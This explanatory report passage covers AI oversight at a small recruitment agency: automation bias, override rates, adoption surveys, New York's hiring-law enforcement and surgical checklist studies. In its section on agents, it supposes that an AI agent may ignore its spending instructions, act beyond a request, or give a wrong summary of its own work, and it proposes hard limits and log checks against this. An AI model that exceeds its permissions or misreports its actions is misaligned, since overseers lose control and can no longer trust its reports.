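At five a month, 100 cases would take 20 months, and the tool would probably change several times before then. The agency should still run the small test, because it can reveal a very bad result. If recruiters caught only 4 of 20 errors, the upper end of the interval would be about 42%, and the owner would know that the review misses more than half of such errors. But the test is too small to compare individual recruiters or to prove that a training session worked, since a rise from 14 to 17 out of 20 could easily be chance.

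The office manager should also count false alarms, since a recruiter who reinstated every rejected applicant would catch all 20 planted errors. Including a few invented CVs that plainly fail the criteria would show whether recruiters are doing this. The result may still overstate how many errors recruiters normally catch if they read more carefully because they expect a test.

Recording the first judgement makes the test more useful. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a way to isolate automation bias by counting how often wrong AI output overturns a judgement that was initially right. Suppose recruiters judge 18 of the 20 planted applicants correctly at first, then change four of those judgements after they see the low ranking. The final score is 14, with two errors from misreading a CV and four from deferring to the tool. Clearer criteria might prevent the misreadings, while hiding the ranking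 for longer might prevent the deference.

Many firms would find it easier to count how often staff override the tool, but Green explains that this number is misleading because people may override good advice as well as bad. If three recruiters each review 300 rankings, of which 12 are wrong, and each overrides 12, their counts are the same even if one corrected every error and another corrected none.

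| Recruiter | Errors corrected | Right results spoiled | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 24 |

All three recruiters override 4% of the tool's results. Recruiter B leaves as many wrong results as if nobody had reviewed them, and recruiter C doubles the number. An override rate of zero is just as ambiguous, because the tool may have made no mistakes that week or the recruiter may have clicked "confirm" 300 times without checking. A sudden change in the rate is a good reason to investigate, but the firm needs cases with known answers to tell whether the overrides were right.

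### When the system acts as an agent

Suppose an update turns the agency's writing assistant into an agent that can search the candidate database, send emails and buy space on job boards. A recruiter could then ask it to "fill the payroll vacancy" and return an hour later to find that it had contacted 40 people.

Reviewing only the final result is no longer enough, because earlier steps may already have affected someone. Errors can also build on each other. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that an agent can carry a wrong judgement through a cycle of acting, evaluating the result and planning again. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

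The agency therefore has to set limits before the agent starts. The Australian guidance tells firms to adapt their risk management to agents but does not include a list of permissions, so the agency has to write its own.

| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Search the candidate database | A separate account that can read records but not change them |
| Draft a message | No approval needed |
| Send a message to a candidate | A recruiter approves it after seeing the recipient, text and reason |
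| Buy an advertisement | At most €50 each and €200 a month, on a prepaid card |
| Reject an applicant or delete a record | The agent has no access to these functions |

These limits have to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. The instruction "never spend more than €200" works only if the agent obeys it, while a prepaid card with €200 on it caps spending either way. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of the AI Act text, similarly refers to built-in constraints that a high-risk system cannot override. The Medicare incident in June is a reason to take such constraints seriously even for an ordinary office assistant.

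Requiring approval before irreversible steps brings back automation bias, because a recruiter who receives 80 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. The agency should require approval only for actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, and let the agent draft and sort freely. The recruiter should also not be able to approve 60 emails with one click without having seen all 60 names and checked several of the messages.

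Logs let the agency reconstruct what happened. The AI Act requires them only for high-risk systems, and a recruiter may not understand a technical log, so the agency needs plain entries such as "14:32, emailed candidate 207 about vacancy 118, approved by Tomas". The AI agent's summary of its work can be wrong, so once a week the office manager compares the log with the sent-mail folder and the card statement.

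Stopping an agent is more complicated than turning off a ranking. If Ines stops it after 25 of 40 emails, some candidates will have an interview time and others won't. Closing the chat window may not stop it at all if the task runs on the supplier's servers, so Ines needs a way to block the agent's account and card, and to see which steps it has finished. She can practise this on a made-up vacancy, with colleagues playing the candidates.

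### Protection for applicants or someone to blame

Green's main objection is that oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. A government or supplier can point to the person who reviews the output, keep using a faulty algorithm and blame that person when something goes wrong. His examples include Detroit, where officials blamed police work rather than the technology after facial recognition contributed to a wrongful arrest. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) also questions whether human review is enough to preserve accountability.

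The agency could easily do the same thing on a smaller scale. Its procedure requires a recruiter to decide on every rejection. If the tool turns down a qualified woman and the recruiter confirms it after 20 seconds, the record shows a human decision under the recruiter's name, but not that the recruiter had 100 other applications to review that afternoon. In a 2025 *Financial Times* interview listed on the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green made the same point about overseers with many cases and tight schedules.

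Oversight sometimes works. Green discusses a counter-example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow them than the correct ones. They had other information about the families and could compare it with the score. The weaker automation bias among experts on realistic tasks also suggests that oversight can work.

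Good working conditions seem necessary for effective human oversight, but they are not always enough. A recruiter with three minutes, the full CV, written criteria and the power to reject the ranking has a better chance of catching a mistake than one with 20 seconds and a score. Defenders of oversight can therefore argue that its failures come from bad working conditions rather than from human review itself. But the Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals who could override the AI and knew which AI was discriminatory, and the discriminatory AI's bias still affected their choices.

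Green proposes that before a public body adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. A small firm can apply the same idea without a public hearing. Before the owner relies on review as a safeguard, the agency measures how many planted errors the recruiters catch and how long the review takes. If they catch too few, the owner can allow more time, use the tool for fewer vacancies or stop using it.

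The AI Act supports this division of responsibility by placing the duties on the deployer as an organisation. The agency's owner should write down the hours set aside for review, the measured catch rate and the number of errors the agency expects to miss, and sign the page. If the recruiters catch 70% of planted errors and the owner keeps the same arrangement, the errors they miss result from the owner's decision, even if a recruiter clicked "confirm".

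## What small firms do in practice

An 18-person agency that kept an AI register, tested its CV tool and measured how many mistakes its recruiters caught would be far ahead of most firms, including much larger ones. In surveys, managers readily agree with the principles but report using only about a third of the practices that would put them into effect. The most detailed figures come from Australia, where the guidance is voluntary. In the EU, the main duties for recruitment tools don't start until December 2027, so a firm that ignores them today isn't yet breaking that part of the law.

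### How many small firms use AI

The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports that 20% of EU businesses with at least 10 staff used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. This is the EU statistics office's latest overall figure. The table breaks down use by business size, combining Eurostat's 2024 figures from Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) with Australian figures from the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*.

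| | EU, 2024 | Australia, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 11% | About 11% |
| Medium-sized firms | 21% | 22% |
| Large firms | 41% | 35% |
| All firms | 13.5% | About 12% |

The size classes don't match exactly. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than 10 staff, while the Australian figure for small firms includes them. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026) also counts firms as medium-sized from 20 staff and large from 200, while the EU thresholds are 50 and 250. The agency is small by either definition.

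Newer European figures are higher, but they also show smaller firms using AI less than larger ones. In Germany, 23% of firms with 10 to 49 staff used AI in 2025, and the share rose with firm size to 57%, according to *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026). Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that SMEs lagged behind larger companies in every country studied. Use is also growing so fast that figures are out of date within a year. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose by 17 percentage points in a year, and that 83% of firms with at least 100 staff used it.

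The National AI Centre's monthly tracker of small and medium-sized Australian firms shows much higher adoption than the official 12%. Saadeldin (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, reports that 43% of these firms had adopted AI to some extent between December 2025 and February 2026. The official figure covers the year to June 2025, but timing explains little of the difference, because the tracker's figure was already 41% for October to December 2024, within the official survey's year (The Australia Today, *Nearly half of Aussie small businesses now using artificial intelligence*).

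The two surveys differ in method. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business methodology* describes a random sample of about 7,000 businesses, of which 87.9% responded. They ticked the technologies they used from a list that included AI. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* describes 400 responses a month from research panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. This survey defines AI broadly, as technology that simulates intelligent behaviour, and includes firms with up to 500 staff.

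Business owners who join online panels may be more likely than others to use AI, so the official figure is probably the better guide to how many firms have adopted it. That figure may still be too low, because an owner who thinks of AI as something the firm buys might not report a recruiter's free chatbot account.

*EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports on a Eurobarometer survey published in October. In the survey, 42% of SMEs and mid-caps (companies somewhat above the SME limits) said they used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps to organise or assess work. Most of these users described their use as limited and experimental, but 36% of all users had the tools monitor performance and productivity. The AI Act lists such monitoring as high-risk if it uses AI to evaluate individual workers, even if the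 firm considers it an experiment.

### Policies, registers, owners and training

Fifth Quadrant, a research company, surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI strategy for its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025). The National AI Centre sponsored the work. All respondents worked for organisations with at least 20 staff that used AI or were introducing it, so the 18-person agency would have been too small to take part. Respondents reported which of 45 practices their organisation had in place and which it planned. The table shows the practices closest to the checks a small deployer needs.

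| What the firm has | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| A policy or guidelines on generative AI that staff have received | 48% of those using generative AI |
| A way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions | 37% |
| A formal process for challenging AI decisions | 36% |
| Ongoing monitoring and testing | 33% |
| Structured records of AI use | 32% |
| Named roles with responsibility for AI | 25% |
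| Required training for people who develop or deploy AI | 24% |
| An assessment of the supplier's performance claims | 21% |

A policy is the easiest of these to produce, since someone can write one in an afternoon or have a chatbot do it. Naming a person takes hardly more work, but it commits that person to something. Some of the 32% with structured records may not have a register, because a folder of usage logs would probably also count as structured records.

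The last row is the most worrying for buyers. Two thirds of the organisations (67%) used AI from outside suppliers. At most 31% of these buyers had assessed a supplier's claims, and the share is lower if some of the organisations that did so were not buyers.

Small firms were not far behind large ones. Organisations with 20 to 99 staff had 13 of the 45 practices in place on average, compared with 16 for those with at least 1,000 staff. The most common practice among the smaller organisations was writing guidelines, at 42%, followed by an internal communications programme and a way for people to intervene in critical decisions. This group included only 97 organisations, so each percentage could be off by about ten points in either direction.

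Some of the difference may come from experience rather than size. Organisations that had used AI for at least four years scored 54 out of 100 on the Index, against 42 for newer users. Among organisations using AI with 20 to 99 staff, 12% had that much experience, compared with 35% of the largest. If experience alone caused the 12-point difference, it would explain about three of the seven points between the smaller organisations (40) and the largest (47).

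The scores make organisations look further along than they are, because a practice in place earns two points and a planned one still earns one. An organisation that planned all 45 practices and had started none would score 50 out of 100, enough to enter the group that Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing". Thirteen practices in place add about 29 to the score, so roughly 11 of the smaller organisations' 40 points come from plans. The 29 and 11 are approximate because the Index gives equal weight to five groups of practices of unequal size.

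Some respondents may also have overstated what they do. The most commonly reported practice, at 49%, was keeping comprehensive documentation of AI development, including the model's architecture and training. But only 34% built AI themselves, and 18% paid a software company to build it for them. Together they make up at most 52% of respondents, so nearly all of them would need to keep such documentation to account for the 49%. Some respondents may instead have counted documents about systems they had bought.

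The monthly tracker also covers smaller firms, though in less detail. Saadeldin reports that about half of the firms using AI check its output before it affects customers. Far fewer tell customers how they use AI or give them a way to raise concerns. At the agency, recruiters would read the rankings, but applicants wouldn't know the rankings exist.

### Agreeing with a principle and acting on it

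Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* surveyed 413 decision makers about 38 practices. On average, 78% agreed with statements that their organisation met Australia's eight AI ethics principles, but only 29% had put matching practices in place.

The 49-point gap depends on the choice of practices, because Fifth Quadrant chose one practice as an example of each principle. The match is fair for accountability, since an organisation that hasn't decided who is responsible for AI will struggle to hold anyone to account. While 79% agreed that their leaders could be held accountable for the effects of AI, only 27% had named anyone responsible for its use.

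The match is poor for privacy and security, where 84% agreed that their systems complied with the relevant rules and 31% had reported security vulnerabilities in AI systems. These answers don't contradict each other, because an organisation could comply fully and have no vulnerability to report.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) also compared confidence with practice and found the widest gap in human oversight. While 58% of respondents were highly confident that people could control their AI systems, only 23% had specific measures for systems that learn or act autonomously. A tool that ranks CVs and leaves the decision to a recruiter may not need such measures. A larger share, 37%, had a way for people to intervene in critical decisions, and using that figure would shrink the gap from 35 points to 21. That is still large, and it fits the experiments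 in which reviewers followed biased advice they could have rejected.

There was no sign of a 2026 edition of the Index by early December, but Fifth Quadrant has since published results from an online self-assessment that nearly 250 organisations chose to complete. Their average score was 44, close to the Index's 43, and Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* treats this as a sign that both reflect the national picture. However, more of the self-assessed organisations fell into the lowest group (31%, compared with 17% in the Index) and the highest (21%, compared with 12%). They also rated their own ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10, while the Index's respondents rated their ability to design and build a responsible system at 7.4. Organisations that look for a self-assessment may already suspect they have a problem.

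Even so, the volunteers had the same weakness. Among them, 53% had involved their leaders in responsible AI and 45% had set up a committee, but only 20% had robust ways to detect unintended effects or declining performance in live systems. Only 21% offered recourse to members of the public harmed by a system. A firm of 18 needs someone to notice when the CV tool starts to misread a common layout, but it doesn't need a committee.

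### Firms that build AI and firms that buy it

Most surveys and interviews mix organisations that develop AI with those that only use it, and much of the research on the AI Act concerns developers. Sillberg and colleagues, who built the TESSA chatbot, list the difficulties that earlier studies found among SMEs: limited resources, little regulatory expertise, uncertainty about risk classes and the meaning of the rules, and the need to balance compliance with developing the system. The last is a problem for a start-up whose engineers must either write documentation or improve the product, but not for an agency that uses AI through a monthly subscription.

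The other difficulties affect both developers and deployers, but in different forms. With little expertise, a developer may fail to document a model properly, and a deployer may not realise that its system is high-risk or may accept whatever the supplier says about it. Asking SMEs in general whether they find the Act hard to apply would combine these two problems in one number, but they need very different remedies. Simplified technical documentation helps a developer, while a deployer would benefit more from a page of questions to put to a supplier.

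For a report published in January 2026, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, vendors and users of AI in education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits. According to the summary in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026), many organisations had no structured way to assess risks to rights beyond data protection and non-discrimination. Their safeguards were fragmented and often relied heavily on human oversight, which may fail if staff trust the output too much. The Agency concluded that self-assessments by providers and deployers are often insufficient because people lack the knowledge and may do only the minimum.

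Public authorities run much of the work in three of these areas (migration, law enforcement and benefits), so the findings apply to a private recruiter with some caution. But a small firm is unlikely to have better methods than a government department with its own lawyers. The agency may also be overlooking access to a remedy, one of the rights that the organisations in the interviews tended to overlook. Ines and Tomas look for qualified people whom the tool rejected, which is close to a test for discrimination, but neither checks whether a rejected applicant could get the decision changed in time.

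### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 places binding duties on firms that use hiring tools. According to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, employers must have the tool audited for bias every year, tell the public and applicants about it, and let applicants request an alternative. Sharma and Molamohammadi reported that one study found audit reports from only 5% of the employers it examined.

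A missing report has several possible explanations, so the other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool. It may use one that falls outside the law's definition, or believe that it does. Or it may use a covered tool and ignore its duties. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart from the employers' websites, and each employer makes the first judgement about whether the law applies.

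The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work on the law. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had trouble identifying breaches, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

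DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one among the same companies. The 17 instances were not proven breaches, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the city, but the difference shows how much a regulator can miss.

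The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to expect more structured enforcement, including more work on the department's own initiative. Enforcement had previously depended largely on complaints, and an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has no reason to complain.

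A missing report would be easier to interpret if every employer that advertised a job had to state whether it used an automated tool. Saying nothing would then be a breach, and a false "no" would be a clear misstatement. An honest employer would only have to write one sentence.

The EU could face a similar problem from December 2027. The AI Act will require the agency to tell applicants about the CV tool, but a private deployer doesn't have to publish its checks or test results. An authority would have to ask for Ines's spreadsheet to find out whether it exists. The authority would learn of most problems from applicants, from the reports deployers and providers must make, or from inspections it chose to carry out.

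### Why firms do so little

Ignorance of the principles is a poor explanation for not acting on them, at least among organisations with 20 or more staff. In the 2024 Index, 67% of respondents had heard of Australia's AI ethics principles before the survey. In the 2025 edition, 94% said they had adopted some AI standard or guideline, whether the government's, an international one or their own. Most of these organisations had still not named anyone to act on it.

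More plausibly, firms don't know how to apply the principles. *Unlocking AI Potential* (2026), a survey by the bank NAB, found that fewer than one in five Australian SMEs believe their workforce is well prepared for AI. The Australian Bureau of Statistics found that insufficient skills were the most common limit on businesses' use of information technology in general, at 16%, just ahead of uncertainty about costs and benefits, at 13%. The Index doesn't cover firms with fewer than 20 staff, so those firms may also know less about the principles than it suggests.

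Only 2% of respondents to the Index thought the costs of designing and building a responsible AI system outweighed the benefits, while 54% thought the benefits outweighed the costs and 44% considered them about equal. But the respondents run AI strategy and have reason to defend it. The small difference between organisations of 50 and 5,000 people is better evidence that money is not the main obstacle, because if it were, large organisations should have done much more.

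Which duties small firms carry out depends partly on how clear those duties are. "Check results before they affect customers" is a clear instruction, and about half of the small firms that use AI follow it. But telling customers about AI is just as clear an instruction, and far fewer firms follow it. Checking benefits the firm by preventing complaints about wrong answers, whereas telling customers about AI may prompt complaints. Organisations in the 2025 Index had similar priorities for the following year, with 27% giving very high priority to data governance and 19% to letting people contest outcomes.

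Many firms may also have judged, correctly, that their risk is low. A shop that uses AI to tidy up product descriptions has little reason to appoint a system owner. In the Index, organisations with the most high-risk uses scored 58 on average, and those with the fewest scored 34. This suggests organisations do more when more is at stake, though those with many uses also tend to have more experience. That judgement is less convincing for firms that use AI to choose between people. Only 13% of respondents were very concerned about bias in decisions, and 36% had little concern.

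Enforcement matters most for these firms, as the agency's figures illustrate. Reviewing all 300 rankings takes 15 hours a week, which costs €30,000 over a 50-week year at an assumed €40 an hour. The agency could be fined at most €90,000 for breaching Article 26. If the owner cared only about fines, the full review would be worth its cost only if skipping it carried at least a one-in-three chance each year of the maximum fine. Ines's Friday check costs about €2,000 a year, so a chance of about 2% would be enough to justify it.

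Suppose, for illustration, that an EU authority caught one breach in 17 each year and always imposed the maximum fine. The expected fine would be about €5,300, which would justify the Friday check but not the full review. Real fines would usually be lower, though a discrimination claim or a lost client could cost more than the fine.

The calculation changes when it includes the applicants. If 4% of the rankings are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, the full review corrects about 300 rankings a year, at a cost of €100 each. That is little compared with an applicant's lost chance of a job. But the agency pays it, and the applicant, who gets most of the benefit, will probably never know that anyone corrected her ranking.

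## Whether checklists change outcomes

The agency's checks are worth doing only if they change what happens to applicants. Surgery offers useful evidence on whether checklists, which are fixed lists of checks or questions that people work through at a set moment, can change outcomes. Hospitals already count deaths and complications, so researchers can compare the figures before and after staff start using a checklist. Deaths fell by almost half in one well-known study, but a much larger one found no clear change.

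### Eight hospitals and one checklist

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist based on World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. The eight hospitals in the study ranged from a large university hospital in Seattle to a district hospital in Ifakara, Tanzania. Staff confirm the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the first cut, for example, everyone gives their name and role, the team confirms the patient's identity and the operation, and the surgeon describes what could go wrong.

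The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 after it, for up to 30 days in hospital. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff gave antibiotics correctly to 83% of the patients who needed them, up from 56%, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 6.2% to 3.4%.

The results from these hospitals describe a whole programme that included a checklist. Each hospital had a local project leader, management support and a full-time data collector. The investigators told the hospitals where their baseline results were weak, sent a training video and visited every site. Three hospitals also had to change where they gave antibiotics, because patients often waited too long for them on the ward.

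Results from individual hospitals make it harder to tell which part of the programme helped. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as counting sponges. One hospital already completed all six for 94% of its patients, and that figure barely changed, but its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The introductions and briefings, which nobody measured, may have made the difference, or the cause may have been something other than the checklist. At another hospital, the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, although no patient received all six steps before or after the programme began. But the share of its patients given antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%.

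The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the operating room did not explain the results, but staff knew about the study even when no observer was there.

### A whole province and a randomised trial

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals introduced its checklist, using data on more than 200,000 operations. The risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the risk of complications was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither difference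 was statistically significant.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, describes a trial in Norway with a stronger design. The researchers drew lots to decide the order in which five surgical specialties at two hospitals would start using the checklist. One specialty started every three to four weeks, so those still waiting served as a comparison. The staff who recorded the data did not know which outcomes the researchers would analyse.

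| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after, eight hospitals | Before and after, 101 hospitals | Start dates in random order, five specialties |
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after | 2,212 operations before, 3,083 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant |
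| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Use of the checklist | Not measured directly; patients who got all six safety steps rose from 34% to 57% | Hospitals reported at least 98% after June 2010 | Staff recorded full use in 73% of operations |

Complications in Norway fell even further, to 11.5%, in operations where staff used the whole checklist. From the published figures, the rate works out at about 15% in the other 820 operations, where staff used only part of the checklist or none of it. That is still well below the original 19.9%. Partial use may have helped, but the mix of patients had also changed, because orthopaedic operations grew from 33% to 55% of the total. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found that the odds of a complication were almost twice as high without the checklist, but they left the 820 operations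 out of this calculation.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, identifies both the changing mix and the missing operations as likely sources of bias. It also describes a smaller randomised trial of 700 patients in India, in which deaths, bleeding and wound problems fell but the total complication rate did not.

### Why the results differ

Ontario's checklists may have had a modest benefit or none. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That range excludes the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals, so too small a sample can't explain the difference between the two results.

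Easier operations might explain part of Ontario's result. About 61% of operations there were day cases, and a fifth were on eyes, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But when Urbach and colleagues looked separately at patients who stayed in hospital, the risk of death fell only from 1.71% before the checklist to 1.58% after it, which could be chance. Ontario's complication figures came from administrative records, which miss some problems but are unlikely to miss many deaths.

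The way hospitals introduced the checklist is a more plausible explanation. Almost all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of education programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. According to Urbach and colleagues, the only other studies with effects as large as the WHO study's had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms when Scotland introduced the checklist nationwide as part of a wider safety programme. Patients who had no surgery showed no similar improvement, which makes a general trend in Scottish hospitals a less likely cause. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the rest of the programme.

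Selective publication may also have made checklists look better than they are. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after they introduced the checklist, and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals, about five significant results would be expected by chance. If only the six hospitals that improved had published their figures, the checklist would have seemed highly effective. A supplier's success story about one customer can mislead an owner in the same way, because the supplier may have left out customers with worse results.

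### Recorded use and real use

Ontario's hospitals may also have used the checklist less than they reported. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, raises this doubt in its title and includes remarks from an editorial on the study by Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. Nobody filmed the operations, so underuse is only a suspicion.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video recordings of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating room with the patients' electronic records. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% according to the recordings. They had recorded the final stage, before the patient leaves the room, as done in 93% of operations but had carried it out in only 80%, so at least six records described a stage that hadn't happened as required.

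Part of the gap exists because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a nurse who silently checked the patient's allergies got no credit. But saying the items aloud is how the checklist is supposed to work. The staff had also agreed to be filmed, which might have made them more careful than usual.

The Danish procedure looked a lot like office paperwork. The checklist appeared only on a computer screen, and one nurse was responsible for ticking every box. The stage before the first cut had eight items, and the team typically finished it in about 42 seconds.

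Other evidence suggests that incomplete use is common. PSNet, a US website on patient safety, summarises a study in which trained observers found teams using the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases. Teams with better communication and more committed surgeons completed more of it. Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations. The odds of death after those operations were about a quarter of what they had been before the checklist was introduced, but they did not fall after operations with partly completed checklists. Much of this difference probably reflects the patients, since teams have less time for a checklist when a patient's life is in immediate danger.

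The Danish figures suggest how much a false record could matter for the agency. Under the earlier assumptions about how many rejections are wrong and how many errors Ines catches, she finds at least one error in her Friday sample of 20 applications in about 46% of weeks. If her record were as inflated as the Danish ones, her spreadsheet would still show 20 applications, but she would be reading about 11, and the chance of finding an error would fall to 28%. Over four weeks, it would fall from about 92% to 74%.

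### What is left when one person fills in a form

A checklist could prevent harm by reminding people of a step, by making them talk to each other, or by giving someone the right to stop the work. The surgical studies support these three explanations to different degrees, and not all three apply to someone who fills in a form alone.

| Possible effect | Evidence from surgery | One person with a form |
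|---|---|---|
| Reminds people of a step | Correct use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83% | Remains, if the form is open while the work is going on |
| Makes people talk | None of the eight hospitals had formal team briefings before; nobody measured the effect of the briefings separately | Lost |
| Lets someone stop the work | The checklist creates a formal pause; the studies did not count how often anyone used it to stop an operation | Remains only if that person has the power to stop it |

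Reminders have the most direct support, partly because the step studied, giving antibiotics at the right time, is itself effective. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced infections by 33% to 88%, and the checklist got the treatment to more patients. Many items on AI checklists have no such evidence. A reminder to "consider fairness" might make a recruiter think harder, but nobody knows whether, or by how much, it reduces unfair rejections.

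The agency's best checks are more like the antibiotics. When Ines finds a qualified applicant among the rejections and puts her back on the list, she corrects that error whether or not checklists improve outcomes in general, but it is uncertain how many such errors she finds.

The evidence on conversation is less direct. The checklist has people who may never have met introduce themselves and state their concerns, which might make a nurse more willing to speak up later. But a parallel study did not find the improvement in operating room safety culture that Haugen and colleagues had expected, though staff said they could handle complex situations better. PSNet also describes a link between good teamwork and full use of the checklist, but this may be because teams that already work well together find a checklist easier to use.

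Ines does her Friday check alone, so she loses this possible benefit. The agency could restore some of it with a ten-minute meeting before she starts. Ines and Tomas would mention anything unusual that week, such as a new client, an update to the CV tool or a vacancy with odd criteria. Ines would then read out one borderline application, and Tomas would give his decision before hearing hers. At €40 an hour, the meetings would cost about €670 a year. No study shows that they would reduce wrong rejections, but they would give Ines and Tomas a regular chance to notice if they read the same criteria differently.

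Whether staff have the right to stop the work depends on the firm, not the checklist. A surgical team that finds the wrong patient on the table can stop before the first cut, but Ines can only hold rejection emails that haven't gone out yet.

### The evidence on AI and software

Research on AI checklists rarely measures harm. Much of it is based on people's opinions of a checklist or on the documents people produce when they use one.

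McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) came closer to measuring outcomes by studying software developers' decisions. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, they presented 11 ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. This made no significant difference to what participants said they would do. Murphy-Hill still called an up-to-date code admirable, according to the researchers' university (NC State, 2018).

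The experiment recorded what participants said they would do in invented situations, so it doesn't show how developers behave at work. It also tested a single reminder, without a manager who enforced the code or a colleague who asked about it. A code of ethics is closer to a set of principles than to a checklist, so the result weakens the case for asking recruiters to read the agency's AI policy once a year, but is little evidence for or against Ines's check.

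More encouragingly, It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website about software engineering research, notes that in the same data, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample was very small, and people who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Still, the agency could begin a training session with the case of a real applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected, at no extra expense.

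In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners over several rounds, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's entry on the paper. They warn that people may misuse a checklist that does not fit their needs. The practitioners' accounts suggested that a checklist could turn improvised habits into a formal process and strengthen the position of individual employees who push for fairness. For example, an employee worried about a ranking could point to an item the whole firm had agreed to, instead of seeming difficult. The study provides evidence about practitioners' opinions and needs, but it doesn't show that AI systems became fairer after anyone used the checklist.

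Related work by some of the same researchers explains why a ready-made checklist may not be enough. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues) points out that general-purpose checklists can be too vague or too remote from a firm's work for people to use. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) notes that people often use fairness tools differently from how the designers intended, partly because of how their organisations work. In the Danish surgical example, what the team did in the room similarly differed from the checklist on the screen.

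Several evaluations from 2026 cover other governance tools, including risk assessments and question lists for suppliers. The table groups these evaluations and the two main earlier studies by what they measured.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics, McNamara and colleagues | What developers said they would do | Stated decisions |
| Fairness checklist, Madaio and colleagues | What practitioners wanted and worried about | Opinions |
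| The GovAI Coalition's questions for suppliers | 39 completed forms and 19 interviews | Paperwork and opinions |
| Fundamental rights assessments, EU Agency for Fundamental Rights | Interviews about how organisations assess risks | Opinions and reported practice |
| The UK's AI Management Essentials | 65 replies to a consultation | Opinions |
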